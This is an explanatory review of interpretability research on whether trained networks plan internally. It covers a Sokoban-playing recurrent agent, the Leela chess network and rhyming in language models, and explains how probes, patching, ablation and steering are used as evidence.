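# Internal Planning and Look-Ahead in Trained Neural Networks: The Evidence and What It Says About Interpretability

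## What it means for a network to plan, and how researchers test for it

A neural network plans internally if it works out later moves or words before it produces the present one, and if that work affects what it produces. Engineers trained the networks discussed here to choose one output at a time, such as the next step in a puzzle, the next chess move, or the next word of a text, and did not program them to plan. A network trained this way might learn to look ahead because doing so helps it choose, or it might rely on a very large number of shallow rules, each linking some feature of the present situation to an output. Researchers have looked most closely at three cases: an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, and language models that write rhyming couplets.

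Researchers often cannot tell from a network's outputs alone whether it looked ahead or followed shallow rules. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) includes a puzzle in which White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then mates with a rook on h4. A player who saw the mate coming would give up the knight, but so would a player who had only learned that sacrifices of this shape tend to work. The same problem arises when a language model has to finish a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", an example discussed in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025). The model could produce a rhyming second line by settling on "rabbit" before it starts and building the line to fit, or by writing word by word and finding a rhyme only near the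 end.

### Layers, positions and training

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which takes a long list of numbers and computes another. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with the input, while the network's weights stay fixed after training.

Leela and the language models are transformers, a design that divides the input into pieces and keeps a separate list of activations for each piece. In a language model, the pieces are tokens (words or parts of words), and a token's place in the text is its position. In Leela, the pieces are the 64 squares of the chessboard, so it makes sense to ask what the network stores "on" the square h4. Components called attention heads carry information from one position (or, in Leela, one square) to another. Leela has 24 attention heads in each of its 15 layers.

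Leela's policy network takes a board position and assigns a probability to every legal move. The complete engine adds a hand-written search program that explores possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without this program, so any look-ahead must happen inside the network. The network picks its move in a single pass through its layers and still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

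The Sokoban agent is model-free. It learned by trial and error from rewards. Its designers did not give it a component for predicting how an action will change the board or a procedure for planning. Other game-playing systems, such as DeepMind's MuZero, have both.

### Definitions of planning

Planning here means using an internal representation of later actions or words, and of what they lead to, to choose the current one. A network that relies on a heuristic instead chooses its output from features of the present situation, without representing the future. Researchers have made this idea of planning precise in different ways, some stricter than others.

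The fullest definition of planning comes from work on Sokoban. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. To count as planning, an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They argue that this is close to the existing meaning of planning in classical AI, neuroscience and reinforcement learning. They drop only reinforcement learning's usual requirement that the agent have an explicit model of the environment, and leave open how it predicts consequences.

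Evaluation is the hard condition to check. An agent that always represented one route to the target and then followed it would have a plan that guided it, but it would never have evaluated anything. Bush and colleagues therefore looked for cases in which the agent first represents an obvious route, then replaces it when that route turns out to be blocked. They describe this part of their evidence as qualitative.

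Jenner and colleagues claim less for Leela. By look-ahead they mean that the network represents future moves along a line of play and relies on them in choosing the present move. Search would require it to compare several such lines, which they did not test. Their puzzles would have made that difficult anyway, since they kept only positions with one clearly best continuation so as to know which future move to look for. Jenner told Daniel Filan, in the interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), that they would ideally have found a clear search tree and had to settle for something much broader. Two quite different procedures fit the broader notion. The network might start from an attractive checkmate and work back to the move that prepares it, or it might try out candidate moves and judge each by its best follow-up. (Later work by Cruz (2025), *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead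 Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, does report evidence that Leela considers more than one sequence.)

For language models, the important distinction is between forward and backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require both for a model to count as planning. In forward planning, an early internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word more than one token later. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the planned word.

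Their example of the difference between the two is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent "Austin" as soon as it has processed "Texas", and it may fail to write "Austin" later if researchers delete that representation, which would be forward planning. But the only word in between is "is", which is predictable without knowing the capital of Texas. Unless the representation of "Austin" helps produce "is", the model has retrieved a fact early without preparing anything. By contrast, the model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". The choice between "a" and "an" depends on a noun that has not appeared yet, so a representation of "accountant" could help produce "an".

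Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, use the same two terms a little more loosely. In forward planning, the model forms representations at earlier positions that encode properties of a later goal word, and in backward planning, it uses those representations to generate the words before the goal word. They require causation only for *successful* planning, in which the representations must affect whether the goal word appears and the words in between must make it more likely. To test thes second condition, they take a finished second line, remove its final word and the whole first line, and have the model fill the gap. If the model produces a word with the right rhyme more often than chance, the rest of the line made that rhyme more likely.

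Nainani and colleagues use a different test. They suppress an early representation of the later word and count the model as planning only if the next word changes, at least one word in between changes, and the later word disappears. This test is strict about causes, but it shows only that the original words changed along with the planned one, not that they suited it. The same model could pass one of these tests for backward planning and fail the other, so two groups that disagree about whether a model plans its rhymes may be using different tests.

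Unlike Bush and colleagues' definition, none of the three language-model definitions requires evaluation. A model that settled on the first rhyme that came up and wrote a decent line leading to it would count as planning a couplet, even if it never compared that rhyme with another. In this respect, saying that a network plans in Sokoban is a stronger claim than saying that a language model plans in verse.

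### Probes, patching, ablation and steering

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recover specific information from a network's activations. The usual linear probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b})$, where $\mathbf{h}$ is the vector of activations, $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a vector of learned constants. The softmax turns the result into probabilities, for instance over possible future moves. If the probe does well on examples it was not trained on, the activations contain the information in an accessible form.

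A probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network, so researchers compare it with baseline probes. Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict the square where a piece would land two turns ahead (White's next move, after Black's reply). It was 92% accurate, while the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights was 15% accurate. Bush and colleagues compared their probes with others that received only the raw board.

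Such baselines don't help with the other worry, that the network makes no use of the information. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) explains that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". A good enough decoder could identify objects from the retina's signals, but it does not follow that the retina recognises objects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same point about "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never read. Hanna and Ameisen add a case in which the future is easy to guess. If a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens even though no planning is involved.

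A poor probe result is also only weak evidence that the network doesn't use an activation. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that some middle-layer activations could flip the answer even though probes recovered little from them. It also found that final-layer activations revealed the count but no longer affected the answer.

Activation patching replaces activations in one run of the network with those from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, gives the example of a model that continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and position they insert the activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts.

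What a swap tests depends on its direction. Copying activations from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Copying corrupted activations into an intact run tests whether the originals are necessary to maintain it. Activations can pass one test and fail the other. If a computation needs two components, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not repair it. If the network has a backup, corrupting one route may have no effect. For this reason, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to the habit of calling whatever responds to patching "the" mechanism, since other components may also affect the behaviour.

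Even so, patching can test whether a model uses the information that a probe recovers. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, use separate terms for the two kinds of evidence. A "planning-compatible representation" is one from which a probe can recover the coming rhyme especially well. A "causally active planning site" is a position and layer where patching in activations from a different couplet redirects the model to that couplet's rhyme. They found many planning-compatible representations at the line break between the two lines of verse, but only one of the models they patched had a causally active planning site there.

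Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero. If the output gets worse, either the network was relying on the component or the removal put the network in a state that doesn't occur in normal use. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the direction found by their probe often spoiled Leela's play, but that arbitrary changes to the activations could do about as much harm, so the experiment provided little evidence about the role of future moves. An ablation therefore needs a control, such as an equally large removal elsewhere. It also helps to amplify the component, because if the network then succeeds where it used to fail, general damage is a much less likely explanation. When Hanna and Ameisen zeroed randomly chosen features (units that each tend to stand for one concept), performance on "a" and "an" occasionally suffered. Amplifying random features did not improve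 performance, but amplifying the features for the planned word did.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to push the network towards a particular output. Bush and colleagues used vectors from their probes. Maar and colleagues took the average activation over lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average over lines with another, scaled up the difference and added it at a single token. If the agent then takes the specified detour, or the couplet ends on the specified rhyme, the activations at that point can control the behaviour predictably.

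Steering a network's internal representations does not settle whether the network normally controls its behaviour through them. Steering at the last word of a line, for example, might install a plan for the next rhyme, or it might only change the network's record of the word it has to rhyme with. The strength of the steering also matters, because it has no effect if it is too weak and produces gibberish if it is too strong. Nainani and colleagues classify gibberish as "can't say", even where it technically meets their criteria.

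Each tool has blind spots, so the best evidence comes from combining tools. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, in a strong case patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Few studies of planning meet all four criteria.

### Planning as a test of interpretability

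Interpretability research tries to explain what networks do in terms of what happens inside them. Planning is a good test of this approach because the claim that a network plans has far more testable consequences than the claim that a unit responds to pictures of cats. If Leela looks ahead, disturbing its internal representation of the square where a later move will land should hurt its choice of the present move more than disturbing its representation of most other squares. If a Sokoban agent relies on an internal route, it should follow a new route when researchers write one into its network. And if a language model chooses a rhyming word in advance and builds the line toward it, changing that word should change the words before it to suit the new ending.

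These claims can fail, and some have. When Nainani and colleagues gave the "grab it" couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, it rhymed with "habit", but they found nothing that met their criteria for planning. Bush and colleagues tested a rival account of their own agent, on which it stores a list of the actions it will take in one step, two steps, and so on up to ten. Probes for these actions did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, so they rejected the account. They call it "falsified", which is perhaps a little strong, since a linear probe can miss information that a network stores nonlinearly. The experiment still tested the account, because the probes could have done much better than they did.

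Another advantage of games is that researchers can know in advance which future moves to look for. In chess, a strong engine can supply the principal variation, which is the best sequence of moves for both sides. Poetry has no equivalent reference, so researchers have to infer the plan from what the model goes on to write.

It is less clear how large or how consistent an effect has to be. Jenner told Filan that the effects in Leela are often big where they appear, but that some puzzles show none even after all the filtering, and gave this as one of the main reasons for scepticism. The definitions above set no threshold for how often a network must plan to count as a planner.

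How researchers arrived at a finding also matters. An advance prediction is a specific claim about a network's internals or behaviour, recorded before a test that could refute it. In hypothesis-led work, researchers decide what to look for before they look, but they may not record a prediction. An opportunistic discovery is something they notice while exploring and test afterwards.

The Sokoban study started from a hypothesis. Bush and colleagues reasoned from the rules of the game that an agent might plan square by square. For each square, it could represent the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. They then trained probes for both. The hypothesis appears before the results in the published paper, but that order doesn't show which came first in the research.

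One of the main findings on Leela began with a chance observation. Vasil Georgiev, one of Jenner's co-authors, was running exploratory experiments when he noticed an attention head that seemed to carry information from the square of a later move to the square of the present one. Leela has 360 attention heads, and one of them will always rank first by effect, so a top rank alone is weak evidence. The group therefore cut the single connection thought to carry this information and compared the damage with that from cutting all the head's other connections. A follow-up like this can provide solid support for a chance observation, but it cannot show that anyone understood the network well enough to predict the result.

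## Behavioural evidence: agents that play better when given time to think

The first evidence that a model-free agent might plan came from how it played, several years before anyone examined its activations. The game was Sokoban, in which an agent pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The usual research version has four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight playing area. The agent pushes a box one square forward by walking into it, unless a wall or another box is in the way. It cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the level is lost.

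Bush and colleagues designed levels in which mistakes are harder to foresee. One box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. The agent has to move that box out of the way first, even though the benefit comes many steps later.

This is the main reason Sokoban is useful for studying planning. A program can also generate enormous numbers of levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising them. The puzzle is also PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

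### The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues tested whether planning could arise in a network with no special structure for it. Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), uses only standard components, whereas earlier designs mirrored the structure of a planning algorithm, such as a search tree.

A convolutional encoder, which applies the same small filters everywhere on the board, first turns the picture of the board into a grid of numbers. Three recurrent layers then process this grid. Each layer keeps a memory for every square and updates it from the encoded board, its own previous memory and the output of the layer below. The bottom layer instead receives the top layer's output from the previous pass. The filters in these layers are three squares wide, so detailed information travels between neighbouring squares,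 but each layer also receives a crude summary of the whole board.

The three layers run three times before every move, using the same weights each time. If $i_t$ is the encoded board at step $t$, $s_{t-1}$ the memory left over from the previous step, and $f$ one pass through the three layers, the new memory is

$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t).$$

A final set of layers converts the result into a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward. The memory carries over to the next move, so the network can continue an unfinished computation. In training, the agent gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, and lost a small amount for every step.

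### Three signs of planning

Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach, looking at what the agent did rather than what happened inside it. They proposed that an agent that plans should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from relatively little data, and make good use of extra time to think.

On unfamiliar levels of ordinary difficulty, the DRC beat every other architecture they tried:

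| Network | Built-in planning structure | Solved after 20 million training steps | Solved after 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep convolutional network) | None | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates moves with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM (memory not laid out as a grid) | None | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Search tree | 1% | 57% |
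| Value iteration network | Dynamic programming | 12% | 56% |

The specialised planners did surprisingly badly, although the comparison was uneven because the value iteration network was far smaller than the rest. Explicit search also kept an advantage when time was not limited. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% of the hardest levels in ten hours, while a larger DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes of evaluation.

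The DRC also performed well on levels with more boxes than those it was trained on. With seven boxes instead of four, its success rate fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for a version with one layer and one pass per move, and 34% for I2A in earlier work. Guez and colleagues also trained both versions of the DRC on only 10,000 levels. The gap in success rate between those levels and new ones was 6.5% for the full version and 33.5% for the small one.

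The third sign comes from holding the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board did not change during these steps, but the network kept updating its memory. The agent then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. An ordinary LSTM did not improve, so having a memory is not enough to produce the gain.

### What the extra time does

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) retrained the DRC for two billion steps and released the resulting 1.29-million-parameter network. It solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium ones. Adding six thinking steps, during which the board stays the same and the agent's chosen actions have no effect, raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points. The benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps.

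The average combines gains on some levels with losses on others. With six thinking steps, the agent solved 6.9% of levels that it had failed without them, and failed 2.2% that it had solved without them. It found a better solution in about 19% of levels and a worse one in about 5%.

The levels that benefited tended to have longer optimal solutions. They also had a characteristic mistake in common. In levels that the agent could solve only with the extra time, it normally placed its first box about four steps too early. In one example, it began by moving a box a single square to the right, and its next push then cut another box off from its target. After six thinking steps, it dealt with the boxes in a workable order. Bush and colleagues found a more extreme contrast in their corridor levels. Their own DRC solved none of the 200 without thinking time and the great majority with it. (They had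 drawn 25 levels and made the rest by rotation and reflection, so the variety was smaller than the total suggests.)

### Pacing

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed, to their surprise, that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. Every step reduces the agent's reward, so training should have eliminated these detours unless they brought some benefit. The researchers suspected that circling gave the agent extra steps in which to think.

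The timing of the cycles is consistent with this, since most began within the first five steps of a level, when a wrong push can do the most damage. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early cycles. In another experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues waited until the agent was about to enter a cycle and held it still for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the path it had originally taken after the cycle for 30 steps or more, so walking the cycle had made little difference.

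They also measured how the agent's plan changed, using a probe that predicts where boxes will move (a later section describes these probes). They scored the predictions by F1, which is high only when a probe finds most of the real pushes and predicts few false ones. On hard levels, plans were worse than usual when a cycle began, with an F1 of 51% against 68% for other steps at the same stage of a level. F1 then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 elsewhere. The number of squares with a planned push also grew faster during cycles, by 2.03 per step against 1.37. Part of this difference could arise because a worse plan has more room to improve, since the comparison matched steps by timing, not by the quality of the plan.

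The retraining experiment provides stronger evidence. The original agent had no option to stand still, so Taufeeque and colleagues trained new agents with that option and penalised it less than moving. If the cycles were a way of waiting, agents should stand still more as the penalty for it shrank, while the total time spent on cycles and waiting stayed about the same. Both happened. Some cycles remained, and a minority are probably accidental.

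The agent could pace without anything like an intention to stall. A probe for whether the agent was currently in a cycle did poorly, which suggests that the network does not represent that it is pacing. Reward alone could produce the habit. According to *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025), a theoretical study, actions that change only an agent's internal state can be useful when they lead to a better choice afterwards, but only if the agent already has abilities that those actions can trigger.

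The benefit of thinking time appears early in training. In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, most of it appeared within the first 70 million of two billion training steps. On hard levels it grew slightly until about 200 million steps, then levelled off. On medium levels it slowly declined, perhaps because the agent got better at pausing without help. Bush and colleagues checked their agent every million steps for the first 50 million, and found that it began to benefit from thinking time as its future moves became decodable with probes. This is consistent with a connection between the two, though many abilities improve together early in training.

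### Memory as a place to continue computing

Sokoban shows the agent the whole board at every step, so memory cannot supply missing information about it. If memory still helps, a natural explanation is that it preserves unfinished computation from earlier moves. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, compared agents with and without a memory carried between moves, giving both about the same amount of computation per move. The agents with memory did better at every compute budget and needed only two to four layers to reach their best results. At the largest budget, agents without memory were still improving at 16 layers.

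They then applied Bush and colleagues' probes to two agents with memory. The four-layer agent started with the more complete plan, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves and played almost as well. It seems to have taken several moves to do the work that the four-layer agent did in one.

An agent can also learn to vary its computation within a single move. In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer that repeats the same block of layers until its move probabilities stop changing much. It solved roughly twice as many Sokoban levels as a conventional transformer with 16 times as many parameters. In the levels it solved, it used more repetitions when more pushes remained. Its designers gave it a way to compute for longer before moving, whereas the DRC could gain time only by making extra moves.

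### Chess without search

In chess, the behavioural evidence is only how well the network plays. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer with 270 million parameters, trained to predict how Stockfish 16, a leading search-based engine, would score each legal move. The program plays the move with the highest predicted score. It reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each of which counted as solved only if every move was correct. Few of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so memorisation is not a plausible explanation.

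Leela's policy network is also strong without search. In the same tests, an older convolutional version solved 88.6% of the puzzles without search and 99.6% with it. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a newer transformer version, using one forward pass per move, won all five of its games against a human rated above 2100.

Ruoss and colleagues credited their network's success on puzzles to good estimates of each move's value, used greedily, and did not conclude that it looks ahead. They also tested whether depth mattered, since a network with more layers could in principle carry out more steps of a search. With parameter count held fixed, puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers and 81.3% with 16, and 32 layers brought no further gain. A learned search would produce this pattern, but so would a network that needs several layers to build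 up complicated features of the position. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), the Leela team's account of its transformer networks, has examples that suggest both look-ahead and pattern recognition. One illustrates what the team calls long-term planning. In another, the network correctly judges a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break and that people tend to recognise by its pattern.

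### Could heuristics do the same?

In either game, strong play on new positions is weak evidence of planning, since a large set of rules can also apply to new positions. The results with seven boxes are not much stronger evidence, because a rule for getting a box past a wall works as well for the seventh box as for the fourth. Much of the ability to learn from few levels could come from convolution, which applies whatever the network learns about one part of the board to all the others.

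The benefit of extra thinking time is harder for the heuristic account to explain. A fixed rule from board to move should give the same move however long the agent looks at the same board, so heuristics could explain the improvement only if they took time to apply. That is possible in the DRC, where detailed information spreads from square to square and the memory starts out blank. The network might, for example, gradually mark the squares where a box would block a corridor, and push more carefully once the marks were complete. It would then benefit from waiting, and training might teach it to pace, even if it never represented a route. Because of this kind of worry, Bush and colleagues treated the behaviour as a reason to look inside the network, not as proof of planning.

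If the agent uses the extra steps to plan, its memory should contain information about later pushes before it makes them. That information should become more accurate while the board stands still, and changing it should change the agent's route. Guez and colleagues did not state these predictions in 2019, but the later probing studies tested all three. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) started from the same behaviour and looked for the mechanism in the weights.

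It was harder to tell from behaviour what kind of planning the DRC does. If it worked like A*, a standard search algorithm, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A* has to examine more positions. Taufeeque and colleagues found at most a weak relationship between the two. From this and other null results, they concluded with low confidence that the agent does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. It might still search with a different heuristic from the one they gave A*.

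## Probing and steering: plans inside the Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues tested whether the DRC uses its extra thinking time to plan. They looked for a plan in its memory, watched how it formed, and then altered it to see whether the agent's behaviour changed to match. They trained their own DRC for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of new levels.

### Two facts about every square

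Bush and colleagues first proposed two concepts that a plan might consist of, each defined separately for every square. Agent Approach Direction records whether the agent will step onto the square later in the level and, if so, which way it will be moving when it next does. Box Push Direction records whether the agent will push a box off the square later in the level and, if so, which way it will push the next one. Each concept has five classes: up, down, left, right and never.

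The classes depend on what the agent does later, so researchers can assign them only after the level has ended. A probe that predicts them predicts this agent's behaviour, including its mistakes, rather than the correct solution.

Bush and colleagues expected the agent to use concepts tied to single squares, for two reasons. A move in Sokoban affects only the squares around the agent, so it is natural to build a plan from local pieces. The DRC's memory is also laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square in each layer, so they expected to find the facts about a square in that square's own 32 numbers.

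Their 1x1 probe reads only the 32 numbers at a single square. Its score for class $k$ is $w_k^\top g$, where $g$ is the vector of those numbers and $w_k$ is the weight vector learned for that class. With 160 weights in total, the probe is too small to compute a route by itself. A 3x3 probe also reads the eight neighbouring squares. The researchers trained both kinds on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 new ones, alongside baseline probes that read the raw board.

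Accuracy would be a misleading measure here, because the agent never again pushes a box off roughly nine squares in ten, and a probe that always answered "never" would look good. Bush and colleagues used macro F1 instead. For each class, precision $P$ is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of the squares in that class that it finds. The two combine into

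$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and macro F1 is the plain average over the five classes, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. The 1x1 baseline for box pushes scored 0.96 on "never" but zero on up, down and left, which gives it a macro F1 of only 0.25.

| Concept and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Approach Direction, 1x1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
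| Agent Approach Direction, 3x3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box Push Direction, 1x1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box Push Direction, 3x3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Adding the neighbouring squares improved the baselines a lot and the memory probes only a little, which suggests that the network stores these facts at the square they concern. The 1x1 comparison somewhat overstates the memory probes' advantage, since one square of the raw board shows only what that square holds, such as a wall or a box. The 3x3 comparison is fairer, and the gap is still large. An untrained DRC would have been a more demanding baseline, because its memory would also mix information from across the board.

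Bush and colleagues also tested probes that predicted only whether the agent would return to a square, not the direction. These did only slightly better, so the network seems to store the direction as well. When the researchers reversed the concepts, to predict which way the agent would leave a square and which way a box would arrive on it, the 1x1 probes did worse. This is unsurprising under the game's rules. The agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square, so the original concepts describe a push with the same direction in the same place.

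### How the plans form

Applying the probes to all 64 squares produces a map of arrows. The arrows tend to join up into paths for the agent and routes from boxes to targets, even though the 1x1 probe reads each square separately and so cannot make neighbouring arrows agree. The maps often contain errors, mostly in the agent's path between pushes, but the network almost always corrects them later.

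The second step was to follow these maps from one pass to the next. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target until they met, and several routes could grow during the same pass. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, a standard method that works from both ends of a problem at once.

The maps also changed in ways that suggest the network was evaluating its plans. In one level, the first map sent a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few passes, a longer route replaced the short one. In another level, the network at first assigned two boxes to the same target, though one of them could not reach any other. By the fifth pass, it had assigned the other box to a different target.

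This qualitative evidence is five examples of each pattern, all from levels that Bush and colleagues drew by hand to make the plans easy to see. The examples show that the network can revise a plan, but not how often it does so in ordinary levels.

They also changed the board during play. When a new wall blocked the planned route, the network found another route in all five published examples. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, it switched in only three of five. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop working on them. A planner that kept comparing routes by length would have taken the shortcut, so the revisions may depend more on whether a route is blocked than on whether a better one exists. (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* later looked for the mechanism of revision in the weights.)

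Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra passes. The probes' macro F1 rose over these passes for both concepts and in all three layers. They interpret this as the plan improving, but it shows only that the plan came to match what the agent later did. F1 would also rise if the agent settled on a bad plan and followed it, and some rise is expected because the memory starts out blank. However, the agent also solves more levels after waiting, so many of the plans probably did get better.

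Bush and colleagues also varied how far ahead the agent had to look, by building versions of their corridor levels with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares. To solve at least half of the levels at each length, the agent needed zero, one, two and three thinking steps, respectively. In the longest corridors, the decoded path extended backward from the far end. Once it reached the target at the entrance, the plan for the first box changed, and the agent pushed that box aside instead of onto the target.

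The probes recovered the direction in which the agent would later walk through each square. This is more specific than a warning that a square is dangerous to block, although a heuristic that gradually added such warnings would also take longer in a longer corridor.

### Steering the agent

The third step tested whether the agent uses these representations. To make the network represent a square at position $(x,y)$ as belonging to class $k$, Bush and colleagues added the probe's vector for that class to the square's memory:

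$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

This necessarily raises the probe's score for the class by $\lVert w_k\rVert^2$, but it is an open question whether it also affects the rest of the network.

The steering experiments used two sets of levels, designed so that the agent normally takes a short route although a longer one is available. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the boxes and targets are all in one region, and the agent can walk there by a short path or a long one. In Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short route or a long one. Each set has 200 levels, made from 25 designs by rotation and reflection. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the longer route.

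On one Agent-Shortcut board, the long path begins with a step down. At every step of the episode, the researchers added the "never" vector for Agent Approach Direction to each square of the short path. They also added the "down" vector to the first square of the long path until the agent stepped onto it. After four steps, the map showed a plan to take the long path instead of the usual plan, which it showed without the intervention. The researchers had added a direction to only the first square of the long path, so the network had supplied the rest.

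The control interventions used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. The table shows the percentage of levels in which each kind of intervention succeeded, averaged over five probes.

| Levels and vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut, trained probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent-Shortcut, random probes | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box-Shortcut, trained probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
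| Box-Shortcut, random probes | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, though their success rate varied greatly between probes. Disturbing the short route in almost any way may sometimes be enough to make the agent take the other route. Trained vectors did much better overall, but only modestly better for boxes at layer 1.

The "never" vectors complicate the interpretation because they may act on the network much as a wall would. The agent might then take the long path simply because the short one looks closed. Bush and colleagues tested this by adding only the directional vectors. Success fell in both sets of levels, but much more in Agent-Shortcut than in Box-Shortcut. The higher Agent-Shortcut success rates therefore depend heavily on closing off the short path. The Box-Shortcut results, though weaker, are better evidence that the agent will follow a direction written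 into its memory.

Steering can also help the agent. Bush and colleagues returned to the 200 corridor levels that it could not solve without thinking time. In one version, they wrote only one arrow, on the target at the entrance, to represent the agent walking into the corridor. At layer 2, this was highly successful at making the agent move the box out of the way instead of pushing it onto the target. In another version, they wrote an arrow only on the box's square, to represent pushing the box aside. At layer 2, this did no better than random vectors, but at layer 3 it worked much better than the arrow at the entrance.

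Bush and colleagues infer that the network checks for conflicts between its plans at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3. General damage to the network is unlikely to have helped the agent solve these levels. The results are also the best evidence that the network evaluates its plans, because changing the agent's planned path altered what the agent did with a box. The check could still be simple, such as a rule against leaving a box on a square the agent will need to cross.

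### The same probes on another network

Taufeeque's group also probed its own DRC. In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) describe the two studies as concurrent and credit Bush's team with inventing the square-by-square probes and both concepts. Like Bush's team, they could predict the agent's future moves and use the probes to steer it. Bush's team also studied closely how plans form and change, and steered the agent along a chosen route through whole levels. The two studies are not fully independent, because Garriga-Alonso is an author of both.

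The steering results look contradictory at first. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues counted how often the agent made the specific move they steered it toward. The box vectors worked a little under half the time and the agent vectors only 7.1% of the time, whereas Bush and colleagues had more success with the agent vectors.

The kind of level probably explains much of the difference. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues built a level with one box and two equally good paths to it. Without intervention, the agent took three steps along one path, then turned back and took the other. Adding agent vectors on the first step was enough to make it commit to either path. In a similar level with two equally good routes for the box, the box vectors had an effect and the agent vectors did not. They concluded that the network relies mainly on its plan for the boxes, and that its plan for its own movements matters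 when the box plan doesn't determine which path to take. This is the case in Agent-Shortcut levels, where both paths lead to the same boxes.

Some interventions failed or had only temporary effects. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues could not make the network push a box against a wall from which the box could never reach a target. The success rate for box vectors rose to around 80% when they counted a square as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. In a nearly empty level, they wrote a roundabout box route into the network for the first four steps. The agent followed it until they stopped, then immediately switched to a route with fewer turns. The network therefore seems to keep recomputing its plan. Bush and colleagues could not have seen this in their main experiments because they renewed the "never" vectors at every step.

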